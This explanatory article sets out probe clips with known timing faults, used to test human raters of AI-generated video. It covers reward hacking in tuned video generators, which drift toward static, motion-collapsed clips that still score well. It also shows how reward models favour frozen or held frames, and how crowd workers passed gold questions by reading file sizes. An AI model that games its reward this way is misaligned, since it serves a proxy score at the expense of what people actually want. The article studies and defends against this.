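# Control and probe clips for checking human raters of generated video

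## Why a study of generated video must test its raters

Probe clips are short videos with a known fault in their timing, such as a frozen picture or frames in the wrong order. Researchers who ask people to judge computer-generated video can mix these clips among the ones under test without telling the raters, and count how often the raters catch the fault. The count gives an idea of what those raters can see. Without it, a finding of "no difference" between two sets of videos is hard to interpret, because people also report no difference when they have missed one.

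Such a check is needed mostly because of how developers finish their video generators, which are models that turn a written description, the prompt, into a clip, often only a few seconds long. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. Developers first train the generator on a large stock of existing video and then adjust it towards what people like. Nobody can rate every clip that this second stage produces, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgements and gives any clip a score. A common training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores *s* so that the probability of people preferring clip A to clip B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), which means that equal scores predict an even split and a wide gap predicts near-unanimity.

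Reward tuning trains the generator's weights (its adjustable numbers) further to raise that score. In GRPO, a widespread method, the generator makes several videos for the same prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the update makes the above-average ones more likely. Other methods calculate how the score would change with each weight and adjust the weights accordingly. In both cases the score is only a proxy for human judgement, and training will push the generator towards videos where the two differ. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the videos get worse.

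A rising reward therefore does not show that tuning has improved a generator, so developers use human raters as an independent check. In the usual pairwise study, raters watch two unlabeled clips in random order, both made from the same prompt, one by the generator before tuning and one by the generator after. They pick the better clip or, in many studies, declare a tie.

### Damage that still frames hide

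Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, documented a failure that such a study would need to catch. They tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, against a fixed reward model. When they optimised the reward without any restraint, the videos blurred by about step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. A rater would be very unlikely to miss such damage. They then added an anchor, a term in the training objective that holds the generator close to real video, and the failure became much less obvious.

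| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 |
| 1000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 |

The last three columns are measures from *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for video generators. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that contain substantial motion. Su and colleagues scored 72 clips, so the fall from 68.06 to 27.78 means that the number counted as moving dropped from 49 at the start to 20 at step 1000. Imaging quality covers blur, noise and over-exposure in single frames, and it fell by only about 5 per cent. Someone looking only at stills from the tuned generator would see slightly poorer pictures and no sign that most of the movement had gone.

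Subject consistency went up, but less motion can also raise this score. An image-recognition network called DINO reduces each frame to a list of numbers, and the score is the similarity of those lists across the clip. The score should fall if a cat's markings change halfway through, but the lists also change a little when the cat turns its head. A clip in which nothing moves has identical lists and gets a perfect score. Huang and colleagues included dynamic degree because "a completely static video can score well" on their other temporal measures.

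A rough calculation suggests that the increase in static clips could account for the whole gain. In other runs of the same generator, Su and colleagues found a subject consistency of 0.98 for static clips and an initial 0.95 for moving ones. With those values, the average would rise by about 1.2 points if 29 of 72 clips went from moving to static. The observed rise was 1.24, though the two values are rounded, so the close match is partly luck. The same pattern appeared when they kept retraining the reward model but left out their anchors. Dynamic degree ended below 20 while the consistency measures rose, and they remark that near-static videos "trivially score high on frame-to-frame consistency".

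This is one run on one small generator, and the paper's other results are less clear-cut. The paper also lists a fixed-reward checkpoint at step 500 with a dynamic degree close to the starting value, but its imaging quality had dropped to about 60. The plot of the reward under the anchor shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. The run therefore shows that reward and motion can diverge in this way, but it gives little evidence of how often they do.

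There is evidence of the same tendency in a larger model. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a generator with 13.6 billion parameters and refers to a "static tendency" when training exploits HPSv3, a reward model for visual quality. The developers countered it with a separate reward for motion. They give no figure for the movement lost, so the report is useful as a second sighting and not as a measurement. Its description of the reward does suggest a mechanism, though. One of the two HPSv3 rewards scores every frame as a separate image and takes the mean. If *q*(*x*ₜ) is the score of frame *t* in a clip of *T* frames, the reward is

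(1/*T*) Σ *q*(*x*ₜ).

Shuffling the frames does not change this sum. Replacing every frame with a copy of the best one raises the sum to that frame's value, so a reward of this form cannot penalise a video for freezing.

Motion collapse, a term from *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), is a loss of movement while the reward rises or holds steady. The paper also shows that several reward measures favour clips with held frames over originals that people prefer. Rewarding motion can cause damage too. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) warns that doing so too early or too strongly can produce high-frequency flicker or camera shake, which raises the motion score but spoils the video. A reward that judges frames singly cannot detect either kind of damage, because both lie in the relation between frames, so timing faults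 are the ones to test raters on.

Dynamic degree already exposes the problem, but it is too coarse a measure to replace human raters. *AnimationBench* (2026) describes the calculation. Software estimates how far each part of the picture shifts between neighbouring frames, sampled at about eight per second, and averages the largest 5 per cent of those shifts. At the 832 × 480 resolution that Su and colleagues used, the average must exceed 11.25 pixels for a pair of frames to count as moving, and roughly a quarter of the sampled pairs must pass for the clip to count as dynamic. A clip can therefore lose a good deal of speed and still count as dynamic, or fall just short of the threshold and still move. Only viewers can tell us whether they would notice or care.

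### What "no difference" can mean

Suppose raters compare clips from before and after tuning and mostly call them equal. This result has three possible explanations. The clips may be equal, at least in anything that matters to a viewer, as the developers would naturally conclude. The raters may have been inattentive, pressing "same" to get on because they were tired or paid by the item. Or they may have been insensitive to the fault, watching conscientiously but missing it because it was slight, the clip was short, or nobody had told them to look at the movement. Inattention and insensitivity need different remedies. Dropping careless raters deals with inattention, but it doesn't help when careful raters cannot tell a walk from the same walk slowed by a tenth.

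*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) shows how much can depend on this. The paper introduces a way to tune a generator using feedback from a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images and video) and tests it on the same 1.3-billion-parameter Wan generator. Sixteen annotators each judged 600 pairs of clips, one from the tuned generator and one from the original, making 9,600 judgements in all. They preferred the tuned clip in 29 per cent of cases and the original in 17 per cent, and called the other 54 per cent ties. The paper attributes the ties to prompts that the original generator already handled well.

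That may well be right. The annotators agreed substantially (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), which people clicking at random would not do. But if a fault is too slight for any of the sixteen to see, all sixteen will answer "same", and that also counts as agreement. The instructions matter too, because they asked about prompt fidelity, meaning whether the people, objects, actions and relations in the prompt appear in the video. A dog that runs too slowly still matches a prompt for a running dog. None of this implies that the tuned generator had lost motion, and its score for plausible motion on a later version of VBench rose from 37.36 to 40.23. But because the protocol includes no probe clips, the ties are not evidence for or against a loss of motion.

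Repeat rating has the same weakness. For LongCat-Video, Meituan trained its annotators beforehand, had three of them rate every video, and called in two more when any two ratings differed significantly. The instructions named "prolonged stillness" as a flaw to look for. But a fault that all three annotators overlook goes undetected, because it causes no disagreement that would bring in the other two.

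Indifferent raters see that one clip moves less but do not mind, and they may even prefer it. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that labellers tend to favour clean slow-motion clips over lively clips with visible errors, and *Aligning Anime Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that clips with more motion are more prone to distortion and get lower ratings for it. These raters have made no mistake, and a developer who wants to know which clips people like can use their verdicts as they stand. The verdicts become misleading only when someone cites them as evidence that the tuned generator still produces as much motion as before.

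### The probe clip

To separate these cases, researchers need some pairs of clips that they already know differ. They make each pair by deliberately damaging the timing of a clip. The damaged version is the probe clip, and the original is the untouched clip. They re-encode both in the same way so that raters can't identify the probe by its compression. Both are mixed in with the ordinary clips, and raters aren't told about them. Probes are similar to the hidden reference in older video quality tests, an unimpaired clip that people rate without knowing what it is, except that a probe has a fault.

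Four kinds of fault cover most of the ground:

- A **frozen** clip repeats one frame for its whole length. In a milder version, the hold-N clip, every Nth frame stays on screen for N frames, so the movement becomes jerky but the clip lasts as long as before.
- A **slowed** clip shows the same action at a lower speed.
- A **shuffled** clip contains the original frames in the wrong order.
- A **flickering** clip has brightness or detail that jumps from frame to frame.

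Frozen and slowed clips imitate motion collapse, and flickering clips imitate what can happen when developers reward motion too strongly. Shuffled clips change the order of the frames but leave each frame intact, so they test whether raters use the order of events at all. The case for including them rests on this design reasoning, since none of the failures described above involves a generator putting frames out of order.

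Suppose a team compares its generator before and after tuning on 100 pairs of clips. By majority verdict, the raters prefer the tuned clip in 23 pairs and the original in 21, and call 56 the same. Without probes, the team would probably report that tuning did no visible harm. Now suppose the team had added 20 more pairs, each showing an untouched clip beside a probe made from it, with ten of the probes frozen and ten slightly slowed. Even if the results on the 100 real pairs were unchanged, how to interpret them would depend on how the raters judged the other 20.

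| Frozen probes marked down | Slowed probes marked down | What the 56 ties are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Raters would probably have marked down a slowing of this size in the tuned clips, so the ties count against one |
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Raters were watching, but the ties say nothing about slight slowing |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Raters missed even a stopped picture, most likely through inattention, and the ties are worth very little |

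The middle row is still ambiguous, because a rater who fails to mark down a slowed clip may have missed the slowing or may not have minded it. The team can find out which by showing the same ten pairs again and asking which clip in each pair moves more slowly. Raters who get nine out of ten right saw the fault and did not object to it. Raters who get about five right, as they would by guessing, probably could not see it.

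## Hidden references, anchors and gold questions in video quality testing

Engineers who test video compression faced this problem long before generated video existed, because a viewer who misses the damage in a compressed picture will also rate it highly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards, first issued a procedure for rating television pictures in 1974, and engineers have since added several ways to check the viewers. Most parts of a probe study come from these tests, but the tests assume that an undamaged original exists, and a generated video has none.

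### Rating a clip against its hidden original

In absolute category rating (ACR), a viewer watches one clip at a time and grades it 5 (excellent), 4 (good), 3 (fair), 2 (poor) or 1 (bad). The average over viewers is the mean opinion score. The method is quick, but a single grade combines the effect of any fault with everything else about the clip. If a clip freezes and has a mean score of 3, it could be a good clip that viewers marked down for freezing, or a mediocre one whose freezing nobody noticed.

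ACR with hidden reference (ACR-HR) deals with this by having viewers grade the unimpaired original as well. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), usually known by its number, P.910, includes ACR-HR as an acceptable variant of ACR. Two Microsoft researchers, Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, reproduce the score that goes with it. For each viewer, the differential score DV is

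DV = V(processed) − V(reference) + 5,

where V is the viewer's grade. Adding 5 means that a processed clip with the same grade as its reference gets a 5.

Suppose a viewer gives the reference a 4 and a frozen copy of it a 2. The differential score is 2 − 4 + 5 = 3, so the freezing lowered the rating by two grades. A harsher viewer who gives them 3 and 1 also produces a 3, because the harshness cancels out. If a viewer gives both clips a 4, the score is 5, which means the viewer rated them equally. That viewer may still have noticed a slight stutter, since a clip with one can still be "good" on a five-step scale. A score of 6 or more means the viewer rated the damaged copy above the reference.

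Subtracting the reference's grade can make the scores noisier. If the grades for the two clips each have variance σ² across viewers and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is larger than σ² when ρ is below one half. The video software company Fora Soft notes in its glossary that P.910 warns of wider confidence intervals for this or similar reasons. Subtraction also limits how far a score can fall. The lowest grade is 1, so the lowest possible differential score is 6 minus the reference's grade. A clip can therefore lose four grades against a reference graded 5, but only two against a reference graded 3.

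This formula appears in the October 2023 edition of P.910, which ITU now lists as superseded. ITU approved a 2026 edition on 29 July, but only registered ITU users can read it for now, so the 2023 edition is still the public version of the method.

### Anchors

Viewers grade a clip partly by comparing it with the others in the session. If all the clips are nearly alike, viewers may give very different grades to clips that barely differ, and after a few very bad clips, a mild fault can look acceptable. ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, therefore recommends that a session cover the full range of quality, or at least include some clips from the extremes. Organisers can present these extreme clips, called anchors, openly as the best and worst cases, which ITU calls direct anchoring, or scatter them through the session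 unannounced, which it calls indirect anchoring.

A low-quality indirect anchor is physically the same as a probe clip, but its purpose is to keep viewers' use of the rating scale consistent, and nobody has to count the viewers who rated it low. Because the two are alike, a session with many completely frozen probe clips may also make viewers more tolerant of a tuned clip that has lost a little of its movement.

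Audio engineers also use such clips to decide whose answers to keep. They use a method called MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), which ITU defines in its recommendation BS.1534. ITU (2021) also describes it, for audio tests, in P.913, a companion standard to P.910. The listener switches freely between the original recording, which is labelled, and several unlabelled versions, and scores each unlabelled version from 0 to 100. One of these is the original again, and two more are anchors, made by filtering out high frequencies. The low anchor has everything above 3.5 kHz removed, which makes music sound as if it were played over a telephone line, and the middle anchor has everything above 7 kHz removed.

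Under the 2015 edition of BS.1534, organisers exclude a listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the test items. This listener has the original at hand and still reports damage in an exact copy, so their other reports of damage deserve little trust. The rule catches false alarms but not misses, since someone who gives every version 100 will never break it. Misses are the greater concern in an audit of a tuned generator. The anchors can catch those, and under the same edition organisers also exclude listeners who often give the middle anchor a near-perfect score. A probe clip extends that second check to timing.

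### Why agreement is not enough

Video tests have mostly screened viewers by how well they agree with the rest of the panel. BT.500 calls for at least 15 observers with normal eyesight and colour vision, and then gives a procedure for removing unreliable ones afterwards. For each clip, the organisers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the panel's scores. They count how many of a viewer's scores lie two or more standard deviations above the mean (*P*) and how many lie as far below it (*Q*). If the scores for a clip are far from a normal distribution, the limit becomes √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. With *L* scores from that viewer in all, they drop the viewer only if

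(*P* + *Q*)/*L* > 0.05 and |*P* − *Q*|/(*P* + *Q*) < 0.3.

Under the second condition, viewers who are consistently harsh or lenient stay, while those who stray in both directions are removed. A viewer who never notices freezing also stays. Suppose ten of 100 clips are frozen and this viewer scores all ten far above everyone else. Even if all ten scores count as outliers, *P* is 10 and *Q* is 0, so the second ratio is 1 and the viewer is kept.

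P.910 has its own procedure, which uses the Pearson correlation between a viewer's scores and the panel's. It also has a newer method that, according to ITS's *Guides and Tutorials*, came out of a collaboration led by Zhi Li of Netflix. (ITS is a telecommunications laboratory of the US government.) The newer method keeps every viewer but corrects for bias and gives less weight to erratic scores. In outline, if viewer *i* gives clip *j* the score *u*ᵢⱼ, the clip's final score is

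Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*u*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢ) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is the viewer's average departure from the panel and *w*ᵢ is larger for more consistent viewers.

All these procedures use the panel itself as the standard, so they share the blind spot of the repeat ratings for LongCat-Video. They can even count against a rater who sees a fault that everyone else misses. In a hypothetical panel, 20 raters score ten clips, two of which are frozen. All 20 give the eight ordinary clips the same scores of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Nineteen raters miss the freezing and give both frozen clips a 4, while the twentieth sees it and gives them a 1. The nineteen raters' scores correlate perfectly with one another, but the twentieth's scores have a correlation of only 0.56 with theirs.

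ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), a technical report on tests with paid online workers, recommends removing anyone whose correlation with the overall scores is below 0.25. The twentieth rater would pass this check. But the report also treats a score more than 3.29 standard deviations from the mean as a potential outlier, and recommends discarding all the work of anyone with more than one. Both of the twentieth rater's low scores are more than four standard deviations from the mean, so the organisers would discard the only correct answers they had. Real panels are less unanimous, which would bring those scores closer to the limit, but the rule would still count against the rater who was right.

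### Questions with known answers

To find out whether a panel has missed something, organisers need an answer that doesn't depend on the panel. The 2018 ITU report recommends gold standard questions, whose answers the experimenter knows beforehand. In one example, which is close to a probe, the worker watches a video that stalls and then answers yes or no to "Did you notice any stops to the video you just watched?" ITU adds that this only works for obvious faults, and that anyone who follows the instructions should find a gold question easy. A correct answer shows that a worker was paying attention, but it is little evidence that they would notice a slight fault. Once workers have seen the question, they also know what to look for in the next video.

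*A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) presents an open-source version of P.910 for online workers with such checks built in. The ITU report uses "gold" and "trapping" interchangeably, but in this system they differ. A trapping clip is an ordinary clip with a text message in the middle that tells the worker which grade to select. A gold clip has no message, but the experimenter already knows that its quality is excellent or bad. A worker can pass a trapping clip by reading the message without judging the video, but should have to judge the video to pass a gold clip.

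A worker goes through the test in this order:

1. **Qualification.** Two plates from the standard Ishihara test check colour vision. For eyesight, the worker must say where the gap is in at least three of five broken rings, which the software sizes to match the worker's screen.
2. **Instructions and setup.** The worker sees examples of some kinds of fault, including discontinuous movement. Counting faint shapes on grey squares tests the screen's brightness, and three pairs of slightly blurred images test the viewing distance.
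3. **Training.** The worker rates sample clips that cover the whole scale, with a trapping clip among them, and repeats this every 60 minutes.
4. **Rating.** Each session has ten clips under test, one gold clip and one trapping clip. The software downloads the videos in full beforehand, so that a slow connection can't add stops of its own, and records how long each one takes to play.

To validate the system, Naderi and Cutler had online workers rate high-definition clips with compression and transmission faults. Laboratory panels of 24 people had already scored the clips. Over six experiments, the workers' mean scores correlated with the laboratory's at 0.952 on average. Five of the experiments used the same clips with different workers, and their results correlated with each other at 0.971 on average. An average of 71 per cent of submissions passed the checks in those five, and 78.8 per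 cent passed in the sixth.

The discarded submissions show how much the checks matter. Naderi and Cutler pooled the five repeated runs and compared the scores of workers who failed each check with the laboratory scores.

| Submissions | Average ratings per clip | Correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 104 | 0.96 |
| Failed the brightness check | 17 | 0.89 |
| Took too long to play the videos | 8 | 0.62 |
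| Failed the gold clip | 17 | 0.57 |
| Gave the same grade to many clips in a row | 6 | 0.29 |

The lower rows average fewer ratings, so they are noisier and the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. But this can't explain the result for the gold clip, because single runs had only about 21 accepted ratings per clip, close to the 17 from raters who failed the gold clip, and still reached correlations between 0.917 and 0.964. Trapping clips made a smaller but useful difference. In a separate experiment without them, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and the share of clips whose scores differed significantly from the laboratory's rose from 16 to 29 per cent.

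A high correlation with laboratory scores is only weak evidence that raters can detect a particular fault. The test clips ran from about 1 to 15 megabits per second, so anyone who can tell heavy compression from light will put most of them in roughly the right order. A panel that could not see one uncommon timing fault could still reach nearly as high a correlation. The gold clip has the same limit because its quality is either excellent or bad, so it tests raters only at the ends of the scale.

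### Workers who passed without seeing

A later paper by the same researchers, *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025), shows that people can pass gold questions without watching the clips. It used comparison category rating (CCR), in which a worker sees the reference and the processed clip in random order and rates the second against the first from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Naderi and Cutler invited back 26 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious. They gave these workers four versions of the gold questions: the original set, one with the source and processed clips swapped, one with random file names, and one with the damaged clips re-encoded, with no visible change, so that their files were larger than those of the undamaged clips.

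Fifteen of the 26 passed the first three versions and failed the fourth. They had evidently been judging by file size or bitrate, since a processed clip normally has the smaller file. At a compression setting that should be invisible to viewers, workers who had passed the original gold questions rated the compressed clips at −1.92 on average, close to "worse". With no gold questions, the average was −1.60, so the original questions made the results less accurate, presumably because people who read file sizes passed them so easily. With gold questions that workers could not answer from the file's properties, the average was −0.09, or practically no difference.

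The new questions screened out 38.8 per cent of submissions. The share of workers screened out may differ, since one worker can submit many times. In the remaining submissions, workers correctly answered 97.5 per cent of a second, hidden set of gold questions.

Probe clips are particularly easy to identify by file size. Video compression stores mostly the changes between frames, so a frozen clip is a much smaller file than the moving clip it came from, even when both are encoded with identical settings. Re-encoding the untouched clip in the same way removes differences in compression quality but not the difference in file size. The organisers also need to hide this difference, for example by padding the smaller file.

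Other workers watched honestly but could not see the fault because of their equipment. Some were controlling a computer elsewhere through a remote desktop, often to appear to be in an eligible country. The connection encodes the picture a second time and can drop frames. In a test with 46 workers, 67 per cent of them on remote desktops, Naderi and Cutler applied nine levels of freezing to videos of people talking to the camera. The two groups gave significantly different ratings for five of the nine. When half of the frames were frozen, in runs of five, the remote-desktop workers did not detect the fault at all, while the others found it severe. Naderi and Cutler suggest that the reference also stuttered on those screens, or that the workers blamed their own connection.

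Raters may therefore miss a fault because it doesn't stand out on their screens, as well as through inattention or insensitivity. Over six months, 68 per cent of 1,834 supposedly American workers on Mechanical Turk used a remote desktop at least once. On Prolific, another recruitment site, the figure was 3 per cent of 3,180.

Naderi and Cutler's remedy is used much like a probe clip. They searched for pairs of clips on which the two groups disagreed, and the two most useful pairs each consisted of a frozen clip and its reference. A worker has to identify the better clip in both pairs, and the software also checks how many frames the browser dropped during playback. Of the workers who passed, 86 per cent were watching on their own machines. However, the test rejected about a third of the people who should have passed.

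In repeat studies, Prolific workers still marked frozen clips down significantly more than Mechanical Turk workers did, even though Naderi and Cutler had already screened the Mechanical Turk workers for remote desktop use. They can't yet explain the difference. Until someone can, a detection rate from one pool of raters is a poor guide to another pool's, and a team should measure it on the same people who judge its generator.

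### A reference for a video that has no original

In all of these tests, the damaged clip is made from a better one. According to Fora Soft's glossary, ACR-HR works only when the hidden reference is excellent. A generated video has no such source, because nobody filmed the scene and the prompt is only text. A clip made by the generator before tuning can't serve as the reference for one made after tuning either, because the two may show different people in different places doing the same thing.

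Naderi and Cutler's comparison of test methods gives some idea of how a mediocre reference affects scores. They took ten talking-head videos of good quality (mean score 4.65) and five of fair quality (3.4), damaged them in 87 ways, nine of which were degrees of freezing, and had workers on Prolific rate them by both ACR-HR and CCR. ACR-HR took about half as long as CCR, but its scores covered less of the scale, particularly for the fair sources. This is probably partly because the ACR-HR formula can't give a differential score below 2.6 when the reference is graded 3.4.

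The hidden reference still helped with the fair sources. Plain ACR scores of individual clips correlated with CCR scores at 0.748, and subtracting the reference's grade raised this to 0.861. With the good sources, it made almost no difference (0.906 and 0.907). Direct comparison seems safer when the differences are small. Naderi and Cutler checked five pairs of compression settings by asking workers to choose the better clip. With good sources, CCR agreed with the workers' choices on all five pairs and ACR-HR on two. With fair sources, CCR agreed on three and ACR-HR on one. Five pairs are too few to put much weight on the exact shares.

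The quality of the source made little difference to the conclusions about freezing, but it did affect those about blur and scaling. The freezing result is encouraging for anyone who has to make probes from imperfect clips. But the fair sources were camera recordings of real people moving normally, with blur or poor lighting, whereas a generated clip can have a sharp picture and impossible movement. Naderi and Cutler also found in 2022, when they compared methods on entries to a compression competition, that the rankings could shift considerably if the source was poor or in slow motion, and a generated clip may well be both.

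A team making a probe can therefore replace the missing original with either a real video or an unaltered clip from the generator.

A camera records events in order and at a known speed, so a real video slowed to half speed shows them at half their actual speed. Real video also usually gets a high grade, which leaves plenty of room to mark the damaged copy down. If raters miss a complete freeze in a clear recording of a running dog, there is something wrong with the raters or their screens. However, raters who detect a fault in real video may not detect it in generated video, since a freeze could stand out more against smooth natural movement than in a clip that already wobbles. Raters may also recognise that the clip is real and so know that it is a test. Using the real video as the reference for a generated clip would be worse still, because the differential score would then include every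 difference between the two, from the scene to the texture of skin.

The generator's own untouched clip avoids these problems. It looks like the rest of the study, and its probe differs from it only in timing, so any consistent difference between their grades must come from the timing fault. The untouched clip doesn't have to be excellent, because the comparison tests whether raters notice a change, and a drop from 3 to 2 shows that as well as a drop from 5 to 4.

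The original clip must contain what the fault removes. Freezing a clip that hardly moves barely changes it, so a rater who gives both versions the same grade has missed nothing. Slowing a clip raises a similar problem. A generator trained on the preference for slow motion that *DenseDPO* reports may already produce movement that is slower than in real life, so the probe's absolute speed is unknown. Freezing can even improve a generated clip. If a hand melts into a table halfway through, a copy that holds the first frame hides the melting, and a rater may reasonably give the original a 2 and the frozen copy a 3. The differential score is then 6, which in an ordinary compression test would suggest that the rater was careless.

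The untouched clip is the better reference for measuring sensitivity, provided that someone first picks clips with clear movement and no gross errors. However, these clips are the generator's best, and raters who catch a fault in them may miss the same fault in its average output. Frozen real videos can serve as gold questions for the simpler task of checking whether raters are watching and whether a freeze is visible on their screens.

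## Frozen and held-frame clips

Repeating frames is the simplest way to damage a clip's timing. Every frame of the probe also appears in the untouched clip, so someone who looks only at stills will find nothing wrong. What raters notice depends on how long each frame is held and how regularly the holds occur.

### Four patterns of repeats

The recipes below come from Li and colleagues' work on motion collapse in software that edits existing videos. Let *x*(*t*) be frame *t* of the original clip, counting from 0, and let *y*(*t*) be the frame that the probe shows in its place.

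- A **full freeze** shows the first frame throughout, so *y*(*t*) = *x*(0).
- A **hold-N** clip keeps every Nth frame and shows it N times, so *y*(*t*) = *x*(N⌊*t*/N⌋), where the brackets mean rounding down. Hold-2 shows frames 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and so on.
- A **segment freeze** stops the picture for the middle 40 per cent of the clip. The frame just before that stretch stays on the screen, and the clip then jumps to where it would have been anyway.
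- A **burst freeze** stops the picture at four random points, for three frames each time.

A clip of 80 frames at 16 frames a second lasts five seconds, and each recipe leaves that length unchanged.

| Version | Distinct frames | Repeated frames | Longest time on one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80 | 0% | 0.06 s |
| Burst freeze | 68 | 15% | 0.25 s |
| Segment freeze | 48 | 40% | 2.06 s |
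| Hold-2 | 40 (8 a second) | 50% | 0.125 s |
| Hold-4 | 20 (4 a second) | 75% | 0.25 s |
| Full freeze | 1 | 99% | 5 s |

The burst-freeze row assumes that the stops overwrite frames and that no two of them touch.

*Jerkiness Measured with Lost Motion Energy Parameter and Percent Repeated Frames*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences (ITS), describes how a 1996 American standard uses the percentage of repeated frames to measure jerkiness, the impression that smooth motion has turned into "a series of distinct snapshots". That description fits a hold-N clip well. But the percentage doesn't reflect where the repeats fall, which matters to viewers. *Perceptual Quality of Video with Periodic Frame Rate and Quantization Variation* (2014) reports that people rate a video with a steady frame rate higher than one that alternates between a high and a low rate with the same average, and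 that the gap grows with the size of the alternation. A segment freeze keeps more distinct frames than hold-2, but it shows them at full speed on either side of a two-second stop, so it may well look worse.

Hold-N makes movement jerky but barely changes the distance covered, though it is easy to mistake for a reduction in movement. Suppose a ball crosses the picture at 5 pixels a frame. Over 80 frames it travels 395 pixels in the original, 390 in the hold-2 version (39 jumps of 10 pixels) and 380 in the hold-4 version (19 jumps of 20 pixels). If a generator halved the movement, the ball would glide smoothly for just under 200 pixels.

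Jerkiness and reduced motion are different faults, and dynamic degree, the VBench measure of motion, can miss jerkiness. It samples about eight frames a second, so it takes every second frame of a 16-frame-a-second clip. If it starts with the first frame, it picks exactly the frames that hold-2 keeps, so the hold-2 clip and the untouched clip get the same result. In a hold-4 clip, half of the pairs of consecutive sampled frames are identical, but the other half show twice the shift. Only about a quarter of the pairs need to show enough motion, so a clip that moves throughout would still count as dynamic. A rater who spots a hold-N probe has therefore noticed jerkiness, but may still miss smooth movement that has become smaller or slower.

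### How reward models score held frames

A video editing model told to change a walking person's clothes should leave the walk alone. Li and colleagues tested whether common rewards would penalise a model that altered the motion. They took 120 edits from eight editing models in VE-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. For each edit, they built a "motion ladder" consisting of the original edit, its hold-2 and hold-4 versions and a full freeze. They then scored all four versions and counted how often one of the three damaged versions scored highest.

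A composite reward, which combines adherence to the instruction, preservation of the source video and consistency over time, ranked a damaged version first in 97 per cent of cases. The separate motion-quality output of the reward model VideoReward did so in 98 per cent. On average, it scored the frozen clips highest at −0.13, followed by both kinds of hold at −0.33 and the originals at −0.65.

VideoReward's overall score favoured a damaged version in 76 per cent of cases, and another reward model, VideoScore, did so in 80 per cent. The paper describes this as the same bias, but three of the four versions are damaged, so random ranking would put a damaged one first 75 per cent of the time. With 120 edits, neither figure is clearly different from chance. These two models seem to mostly miss the fault, whereas the composite and the motion-quality output reward it.

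The composite's term for consistency over time accounts for much of its preference. Without that term, its 97 per cent fell to 62, which is below chance. One consistency measure, which compares frames with DINO as VBench does, averaged 0.869 for the originals, 0.919 for hold-2, 0.950 for hold-4 and 1 for the frozen clips. If the score is an average over neighbouring frames, holding frames raises it because identical pairs lose nothing. The originals fall 0.131 short of a perfect score. In a hold-2 clip, about half of the neighbouring pairs are identical, so the other half must lose about 0.162 each to give the observed average. Those pairs span twice as much time as pairs in the originals but lose only about a quarter more, so the gain from identical pairs outweighs the loss from bigger jumps.

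An automatic judge can also catch a full freeze but miss milder faults. Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a vision-language model, to rate another set of edits from 1 to 7. The frozen clips averaged 3.71, compared with 5.29 for the originals, but hold-2 averaged 5.38 and hold-4 averaged 5.29. A simple classifier using the internal representations of their own base reward model distinguished frozen clips from originals with 96.2 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 52.9 per cent for either hold, which is close to guessing.

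### How people judged the same faults

To find out whether people would agree with the rewards, the researchers recruited 25 raters on Prolific, all fluent English speakers with at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of 95 per cent or more. The study had 100 trials built from 30 source videos. Five people judged each trial, which gave 500 votes. Each person judged about 20 trials after three practice trials.

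In every trial, the rater saw an editing instruction above two looping clips, placed side by side in random order, and had to watch each clip for at least five seconds. Raters then judged which clip better executed the instruction, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B" with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers dropped the middle answers and counted the rest as votes for one clip or the other.

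Thirty trials compared an original edit with its hold-2 version, and 30 compared an original edit with its hold-4 version. Thirty more used a flow-swap clip, which contains plausible movement from the wrong video. To make one, the researchers ran RAFT, a program that estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, on a different source video. They then warped the first frame of the edit, step by step, to follow that movement. A flow-swap clip has plenty of motion, so it tests whether people just choose the clip that moves more. The last ten trials were a control that used two genuine outputs of the editing model.

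Raters preferred the original to hold-2 in 96 per cent of votes, to hold-4 in 98 per cent and to the flow-swap clip in 100 per cent. In the control, 62 per cent preferred the output listed first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 74, which includes an even split. The table compares the human votes with how often each reward matched the majority of raters on the same trials, excluding trials that the reward scored as ties.

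| Judge | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Flow-swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (votes for the original) | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Composite reward | 23% | 13% | 60% |
| VideoScore | 33% | 44% | 59% |
| VideoReward, overall | 53% | 47% | 63% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues' motion-aware reward | 90% | 93% | 77% |

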